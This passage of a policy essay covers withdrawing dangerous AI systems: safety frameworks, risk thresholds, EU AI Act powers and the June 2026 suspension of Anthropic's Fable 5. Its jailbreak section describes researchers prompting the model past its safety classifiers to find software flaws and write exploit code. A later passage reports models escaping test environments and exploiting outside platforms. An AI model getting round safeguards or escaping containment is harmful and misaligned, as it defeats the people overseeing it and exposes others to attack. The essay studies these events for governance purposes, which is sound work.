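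The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned it might if competitors made no similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic had let people think the pledge was binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company would not keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

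### Grading the commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed comparison of these policies, graded 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Each grade was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the company's published policy addressed the criterion. One researcher first graded three of the areas and a second graded the fourth, then two others checked the grades for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

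Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta got 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, but only 10% for combining severity with probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI sets its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. These definitions describe the missed harm in the cost rule, but neither company sets the threshold by stating what probability of such an event it would accept.

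The policies are also vague about systems already deployed. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy commits the company to halting development if safeguards are inadequate at the Critical level but does not address withdrawal after deployment. The Anthropic policy they assessed, version 2.2, treats withdrawal as a last resort. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are material and unjustifiable.

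These grades measure what companies have written down. A careful company with a short policy can score worse than a careless one that promises a lot, and a company can get credit for a threshold that is far too high. The rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta scores 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it covers more than published policies. Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, which helped write one of the graded policies, from the Emirati company G42. But they published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 grades, so readers can check them. The finding about risk tolerances is also less open to dispute than the rankings, since it rests mostly on a number being missing.

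### Should risk determine the threshold?

A company could fill that gap by setting a risk threshold, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether a system stays in service.

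Suppose a company will accept at most a 2% chance per year that its model enables a major cyberattack, and expects 20 capable groups to attempt one each year. If the model gives each group a 1% chance of succeeding where it would otherwise have failed, the chance of at least one such success is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To stay within 2%, the company must keep each group's chance to about 0.1%. It then looks for the capability level at which an unprotected model would exceed that figure, and requires stronger safeguards for models at or above that level.

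A risk threshold gives the capability threshold a stated purpose. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable once a valuable product is ready. Because a risk threshold does not specify how to reduce the risk, companies remain free to find better safeguards.

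The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. If 100 groups attempt a major attack instead of 20, the same safeguards allow about a 10% chance of one succeeding, five times the accepted level. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or that companies ask separate assessors to judge separate steps in an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result.

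Companies cannot simply copy an acceptable level of risk from another industry, because accepted levels vary widely. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, accepted frequencies in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Part of that range reflects differences in benefits and in the cost of safety measures. Companies would also have to estimate these benefits and costs for AI.

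The two-level scheme in British nuclear regulation seems easier to apply to AI. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI regulator could require withdrawal above one level and the best practicable restrictions between that level and a lower one. A small change in an uncertain estimate would then not move a system from normal service to a ban.

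Koessler and colleagues make a good case for letting risk inform capability thresholds before release, but capability is a poorer trigger after release. A leaked jailbreak or a failed filter can multiply the risk overnight without changing what the model can do, so no capability threshold would be crossed. Decisions about deployed systems therefore need at least a rough estimate of risk, along with triggers based on observed events. Koessler and colleagues propose that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more tests. These responses are sensible when the estimate is worrying but too weak to justify withdrawal.

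### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has far better data than AI, but even there a risk estimate failed to prevent a disaster. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

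In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, MCAS would cause more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the 737 MAX fleet. The FAA judged the risk unacceptable in the long run but tolerable until the fix was ready, which it expected by April 2019. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a failure similar to one in an earlier crash, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then did so on 13 March when new evidence linked the two crashes. The US House Transportation Committee made the staff analysis public in December 2019.

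A probability has to cover the same period as the decision it is used for. The estimate of 15 crashes covered several decades and an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying that winter. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to roughly one per 10,000 aircraft-years. The planes in service would fly for about 150 aircraft-years before April, so the chance of another crash in that time was around 1.5%. Under the cost rule, that justifies grounding if a crash is at least 65 times as bad as keeping the fleet on the ground for those months. People could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

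The larger problem was the estimate's assumption about crews. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said the analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 would follow the new instructions and respond correctly within ten seconds, amid a confusion of alarms. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in a hundred, the chance of another crash before April would have been about 15% instead of 1.5%. The crash that followed was strong evidence that the instructions worked less well than the FAA had assumed, because it was about ten times as likely under the higher figure. It was not proof, since events with a 1.5% chance do happen.

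The instructions had the same role as the restriction in the three-action example, where the best choice depends on how much risk the restriction removes. OpenAI's decision to release Astra rests on a similar judgement about safeguards, which attackers will look for ways around. An operator that keeps a dangerous system in service under restriction should therefore test the restriction first and decide in advance what evidence of its failure would lead to withdrawal.

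The 737 MAX also shows that returning to service can require much more than staying in service. In November 2018, added instructions for pilots were enough to keep the plane in service. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding, with redesigned software and new pilot training.

### When people depart from the score

A threshold has little effect if decision-makers routinely set it aside. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges had to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring money, or give a reason for not doing so. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson, analyzes more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change.

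The law changed how judges set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges overrode the recommendation more often than not, and they gradually returned towards their old habits. Missed court appearances and new offences before trial also increased somewhat. Some overrides may therefore have prevented harm, but the study can't show which ones, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Similarly, nobody knows what a withdrawn AI system would have done if it had stayed in use.

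Requiring Kentucky's judges to give reasons did not keep them close to the recommendations. An AI developer's staff may face stronger pressure to depart from a threshold, since withdrawal would hurt their own company. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating some responses and backing others with penalties. That limits convenient exceptions but also prevents useful ones, such as acting on the unease of GPT-4o's expert testers. One compromise is to let staff impose a stricter measure at once but require someone outside the product team to approve a more lenient one. The operator would also need to record what happened after each override to check whether the exceptions were good decisions.

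Developers can also avoid overriding a threshold by changing it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. In August 2026, two weeks before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. New evidence can justify such revisions, but outsiders can only judge them if the developer publishes the old and new thresholds, its reasons for the change, and its current systems' scores on both.

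## Who can order a withdrawal, and the Claude Fable 5 case

When a developer overrides or rewrites its own thresholds, a dangerous system may stay in service unless someone with legal power over the developer steps in. In the European Union, the AI Act gives this power to national authorities and the European Commission. The United States has no comparable law for frontier models, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls, which are designed to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to force Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

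### Powers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act separates withdrawal, which stops further supply of a system, from recall, which takes the system back from organisations that already have it or disables it for them. When people use a model over the internet, the developer can do both by switching off access. Four articles of the Act cover these measures.

| Article | Who acts | Test | What can follow | Position in December 2026 |
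|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The provider of a high-risk system | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediate correction, disabling, withdrawal or recall | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 with the other high-risk rules |
| 79 | A national market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most | In force since 2 August 2026, but most high-risk requirements are not |
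| 82 | A national market surveillance authority | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | Measures to remove the risk, by a date the authority sets | Of little use until the high-risk rules apply |
| 93 | The Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

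Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must first evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority sets the provider a deadline for corrective action. If the provider fails to act adequately, the authority can ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in that country, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If anyone objects, the Commission must decide whether the measure was justified, normally within six months of the notification.

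This procedure lets other countries challenge the first authority's judgement and gives the provider several months in which the decision may be reversed. For now, authorities can use it mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of transparency duties.

Article 82 matters because a system can meet every requirement of the Act and still be dangerous. For example, someone might discover a new method of attack after the provider has done all the required tests. Without this article, an authority would have to find a breach before it could act on the risk.

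Frontier developers today fall under the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request measures from the provider. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and the Commission can turn any commitments the provider offers there into binding ones. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

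Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the far more drastic power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is subject only to the general condition that action must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would presumably need strong evidence to defend a withdrawal in court, but the article does not specify how strong.

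None of these articles gives a numerical threshold for withdrawal. Article 79 borrows its definition of risk from general product law, which covers products that could cause harm beyond what people consider "reasonable and acceptable" in their use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold determines which duties apply to the provider, but not when a model must leave the market. The Act also has no equivalent of the Safety Gate matrix for turning evidence about a model into a rating.

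No authority is publicly known to have ordered a withdrawal under these articles. The Commission made requests for information in August 2026, but that is an earlier stage, in which it gathers documents that might lead to an evaluation.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

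At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

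Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that this appears to be the first time Washington has forced a commercial AI product offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Its client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on their users' nationality.

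The government formally chose a restriction, but it became a withdrawal because the operator could not apply it. A restriction only works if someone has already built the means to enforce it. A developer that can already verify some users' identities can keep serving them, and a government that knows this has less reason to limit itself to doing nothing or cutting everyone off.

Nationality was also a poor indicator of danger. A jailbreak that helps foreign attackers helps American ones just as much, and foreign security staff who wanted to repair software lost access along with everyone else. The order probably took this form because the government had export controls available, which concern access by foreigners.

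On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the less protected model, to a small group of known US organisations. The heavily protected model stayed offline for the public. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described "significant progress" in the talks. This order of return is reasonable if the assessor scores the whole system, including who can reach it, and not just the model.

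The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the outage at 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

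These commitments concern Anthropic's future conduct. Neither side published a level of risk that Fable 5 had exceeded in June or had fallen below by July, so nobody outside the talks can tell what another developer would have to show in Anthropic's position. The agreement also did not remove the government's power to impose export controls again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

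### The disputed jailbreak

Most of what is known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued its directive after learning of the Amazon report.

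Anthropic's first statement, on the evening of the order, described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The statement did not mention exploit code, but the later account did. It added that Anthropic had tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same demonstration of the exploit.

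This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on easy, known flaws might also work on harder ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but an outsider would want to see it tested on difficult targets before accepting that.

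Anthropic explains its view with the idea of a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor and said nobody had found a universal one, even though the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours looking before launch.

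In its first statement, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new frontier releases. The argument is sound if the government's test was only whether a narrow jailbreak existed. Every current model has some, so that test would flag every system and have a specificity of zero. But the directive gave no details of the national security concern, and officials may have applied a different test or known something about particular attackers.

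According to the same statement, nobody had told Anthropic about a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. A search of the company's own records would be more reassuring. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and those logs might show whether anyone else had used Amazon's technique in the three days before the shutdown.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The 99% applies to one known technique, and attackers will look for variations. Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many. Even a small error rate could affect many requests. If one coding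 request in 10,000 used the technique and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for each attack it stopped.

Requests blocked by the classifier that ended the dispute go to Opus 4.8, which was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak added nothing, the classifier also adds little protection while causing more refusals for users. If the classifier does prevent real harm, the jailbreak was more serious than Anthropic said. The classifier may still be worthwhile as a precaution against more powerful variations of the technique, but Anthropic does not make that argument.

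One independent body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict is public only through Anthropic's account, without test results. It also covers the safeguards in place when the government issued its original order, which makes that order harder to understand.

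The government's public statements are brief. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say what the danger was or why it had passed. The word "approve" is awkward because President Trump's executive order of 2 June, ten days before the directive, had set up only voluntary testing. Within a month of that order, a commercial model had needed the government's approval to stay on the market, although the order, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes, explicitly ruled out using the testing framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

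### What a published score would have changed

If Anthropic and the government had agreed on the CJS scale before the suspension, the dispute would have been about capability gain. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored zero, and officials could have tested that claim on other models in an afternoon.

The score could also have narrowed the choice of response. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that developers should handle a jailbreak scored zero under the Frontier Model Forum's later framework through ordinary policies and security ratings, not ignore it. That would include a patch but not a worldwide suspension.

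This benefit depends on linking scores to actions, which Anthropic has done only for the most severe class of jailbreak. In June, it promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed one. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, by which point a great deal of harm would have happened. Anthropic did not promise to take the model offline, and its promise would not have helped a government decide whether to suspend a model over a moderately severe jailbreak.

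A score would not have bound the government either, because no industry scale limits the use of export controls. An official can accept a low score and still argue that a hostile state is about to exploit the jailbreak. The four axes cover the technique and what it unlocks, but not who is trying to use it or against whom, which is what an intelligence agency is most likely to know.

Officials would also have had little reason to trust a score of zero that Anthropic gave to a jailbreak of its own model, so CAISI, or another body with access to the models, would have had to repeat the comparison. Even with an agreed score, Anthropic would still have had no way to sort users by nationality, so the result would have been the same once the government issued this particular order.

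### Acting fast and giving reasons

The case for acting first and explaining later rests on the speed of cyberattacks, since an attacker with a working jailbreak can begin searching for flaws within minutes. A public explanation may also teach others how to do the same, and governments hold intelligence about attackers that they cannot share without exposing a source. If officials have to convince a developer before they act, a developer that doubts the danger can delay them while it gets worse. Officials can lift a suspension as quickly as they impose it, so they may reasonably prefer the risk of suspending a model unnecessarily to the risk of acting too late.

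In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence. The company complied but called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its complaint is self-interested, but giving reasons would also help the government. Without them, a developer can't fix the flaw or point out a mistake, such as a belief that no other model can do the same thing. An unexplained order may also make other companies reluctant to write down what they find, after seeing a report by one company's researchers lead to the withdrawal of another's product.

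American law gives a company in this position limited means to challenge a directive. If the directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's controls, the company could not use the ordinary statute for challenging agency decisions in court. It could still appeal within the department and bring constitutional claims. Anthropic resolved the matter through talks, so no court has examined the directive.

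Under EU law, an authority that acts against an AI system must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the decision. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case, it may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Providers of general-purpose models have the same rights.

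Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 that a government can act quickly and still give reasons. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI, without hearing the company first, to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority published its grounds, including the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on personal data. On 11 April it set conditions for the service's return, and ChatGPT was back on 28 April. The block lasted longer than the suspension of Fable 5, but OpenAI and its users knew what had to change. The Italian case involved no military secrets, so the authority could publish its grounds with little risk.

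A quick review also makes it more reasonable to act on weak evidence, because it reduces the harm from a mistaken suspension. Suppose that leaving a dangerous jailbreak open would be as bad as 180 days of needless suspension. If a mistaken suspension lasts 18 days, the rule for weighing the two errors justifies suspending the system when the probability of danger exceeds 18/(18 + 180), or about 9%. If a review ends mistaken suspensions after two days, the threshold falls to 2/(2 + 180), or about 1%. This assumes that the review rarely returns a dangerous system to service. If that holds, officials who want the freedom to act early have a strong reason to accept a quick review.

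Such a review is possible even when the evidence is secret. A judge or a technical body with security clearance can examine it in private, while the company and the public get a summary that leaves out the method of attack. In US federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. Under a similar limit on AI suspensions, the government would have had to justify the order on Fable 5 before its third week. Who bears the burden when the limit runs out matters more than its exact length. In June, Anthropic had to win the government's agreement to get its models back, and the government did not have to show that they were still dangerous.

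### Proposals for new powers

In the second half of 2026, lawmakers, companies and experts proposed several ways to block or shut down AI systems. The table compares four of them, using details from Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), MeriTalk, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

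| Proposal | Who could stop a system | Test | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | The system is potentially dangerous | The department could order it disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative |
| American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | The federal government, after review by the National Security Agency (NSA) | The model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Review before release, lasting 30 days and extendable by 30 |
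| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | No other federal agency could suspend the model |
| California expert panel | State officials | They deem the system dangerous and the company refuses to contain it | Immediate emergency shutdown |

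None of these proposals is law. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House and Senate versions of the Sanders and Casar bill are both in committee. Anthropic's text is an early private draft that it has shared with members of Congress, and the California panel's recommendations need legislation to take effect.

Only Anthropic's bill sets a numerical test for blocking a model. It counts only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The company's earlier public framework, from June, was broader. It covered any model posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and listed AI that automates its own research as a fourth danger, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also proposed fines based on a company's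 worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations.

The bill specifies how severe the harm must be in numbers, but "foreseeable" leaves the probability open. Suppose that blocking a model costs its developer and customers $100 million and the harm would cost $1 billion. The cost rule then supports a block if the probability of harm exceeds about 9%. If the harm would cost $10 billion, a probability of 1% is enough. Two judges who agreed on all the facts could reach opposite decisions if one took "foreseeable" to mean likely and the other took it to mean possible. The bill would be clearer if it required an estimate of the probability and set a lower minimum probability for greater harm.

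Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a judge in Anthropic's own case. On the evidence now public, it would probably have failed, because a jailbreak that reproduces what eight other models can do is unlikely to create a new billion-dollar risk. That favours the procedure, although Anthropic had an interest in proposing a bill that would have prevented its own suspension. The test is also hard to meet, as Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

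Gottheimer and Lawler's bill mostly concerns what happens before a model is released. According to the MeriTalk article, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This exception protects companies from indefinite delay, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed. The reviews would cover first releases and releases after substantial changes, so they would not cover a jailbreak discovered three days after launch. Extensive government testing before launch did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5.

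The California proposal fits that situation better, because its first test is whether the company will act. The panel also recommends that large developers show they can shut down their models, and OpenAI has backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considers technical kill switches redundant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours, which supports her view for models that run on their developer's servers. Agents that have left their test environment and reached other people's computers may be harder to stop. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped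 testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Using any of these powers would require someone to judge how dangerous a system is, and two proposals from November address this. The panel wants California to license independent auditors and consider assigning them to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. Jefferson Public Radio quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR, who told state senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to keep the labs happy.

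The other, an unsigned policy paper titled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a common federal hazard scale. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of hazard for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as bank examiners do in large financial institutions, and would have full access to facilities and models.

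The paper models its scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive material a facility holds, which staff can measure, and the department assigns them before accounting for most safety features. An AI scale built the same way would put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same level, because they share a model, and examiners would separately check whether each had the safeguards that level requires. But AI has no comparable quantity to measure. The level also would not change if a jailbreak defeated the safeguards of a model already in use, so examiners would have to notice the failure.

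Examiners might work quickly. An examiner working at Anthropic on 12 June could have obtained Amazon's report, run the same prompts on other models and told the government the result that night. However, the framework does not specify whether examiners could order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The consequences it describes, for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, are civil liability and penalties for companies that conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warnings or misrepresent their systems. The power to restrict or withdraw a model based on its risk score would have to come from elsewhere.

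Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that such power should follow independent safety testing and that the government should be able to block models it considers unsafe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports Casar's reply that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". They disagree mainly about what companies may build, and even if future systems were banned, officials would still have to decide when to withdraw the ones already in use.

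Federal legislation could take a long time. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects Democrats to have a new opportunity to legislate when they take control of Congress in 2027, but President Trump resists rules that could hinder the industry. The accord he signed with the heads of six technology companies in September relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. Until Congress acts, the government can still use export controls against a deployed model, as it has already done, with no published threshold for withdrawing a model or allowing its return.

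## Testing whether a risk score predicts harm

A law can give officials the power to withdraw any AI system above a certain risk score, but that power is only useful if high-scoring systems are more likely to cause harm. Researchers test a scoring tool in stages, and a tool can pass one stage and fail the next. They check whether different assessors give the same case the same score, whether harm is more common in higher-scoring cases, and whether the predicted rates of harm match the actual rates. They then repeat these checks on cases from another place or time. Last, they test whether people who have the score make better decisions than people who don't.

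### Agreement between assessors

If a risk score depends on who assigns it, so does the decision based on it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, a survey of CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, found that professionals answered three CVSS questions inconsistently: how close an attacker has to get, whether a user has to act first, and whether the damage spreads.

An assessor's answer to a single question can change a flaw's rating. A worst-case flaw scores 9.8, which is critical, if an attacker can reach it over the internet, but 8.4, which is high, if the assessor decides that the attacker needs access to the machine itself. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to give federal agencies 15 days to repair critical flaws in systems reachable from the internet and 30 days for high ones, so a disagreement about that question could double the deadline.

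Inconsistent grading also weakens prediction. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between cases. In the standard model of measurement error, the correlation between a score and an outcome is proportional to the square root of the score's reliability. At a reliability of 0.5, the correlation falls to about 71% of what perfectly consistent grading would give.

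Close agreement does not guarantee good prediction, though. The revised VRAG adds up 12 fixed facts from a man's file, and assessors rarely disagree about them. *An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children*, a study that used the instrument, cites an agreement of 0.97 out of 1 but an AUC of only 0.66 for violent reoffending. Designers of an AI score could get similar agreement by choosing items that anyone can look up, such as the amount of computing used in training, even if they have little to do with harm.

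### High scores and later violence

Courts and hospitals have used violence risk assessments long enough for researchers to check them against what people later did. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined replication studies covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. In the median sample, 41% of those rated at moderate or high risk of violence later committed a violent offence. The National Elf Service, a health research site, gives the corresponding figures as 23% for sexual offences and 52% for offences of any kind in its summary, *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*.

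The instruments did better at picking out people who were safe to release. In the median sample, 91% of those rated low risk committed no violent offence. Fazel and his co-authors calculated that a court relying on a violence instrument would have to detain about two people to stop one from offending, and could release about ten low-risk people for each one who went on to offend.

The success with low-risk cases would mean less for AI systems, because serious harm is likely to be much rarer. In the invented population of 1,000 systems, 98% of all systems are harmless, compared with 99.5% of the unflagged ones. When so few systems are dangerous, almost any instrument will look reliable on the systems it clears.

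The 2023 review by Ogonah and colleagues covered 50 studies of patients after discharge from forensic hospitals. Pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 for the Static-99 to 0.72 for the ten historical items of the HCR-20. The full HCR-20 had an AUC of 0.69, so adding the items that can change did not visibly improve accuracy. This is a problem for designers of an AI risk score, who need such items so that repairing a system can lower its score.

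Ogonah and colleagues also judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of weak statistical analysis. In 47 of them, researchers counted new offences from sources such as police or court records, so they missed unreported violence. A study of AI systems that relied on incident reports would also miss unreported harm. The third version of the HCR-20, published in 2013, still had too few suitable studies to be included in the pooled results. AI developers replace their models within months, so a score validated on one generation will usually be applied to the next.

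### Whether the predicted rates hold elsewhere

Many instruments give a rate of harm for each score, but those rates depend on the population. Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014), in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, collected results for nine instruments and 13,045 people. The rate of violence among people labelled high risk varied widely, even for the same instrument, and was higher in samples where violence was more common overall.

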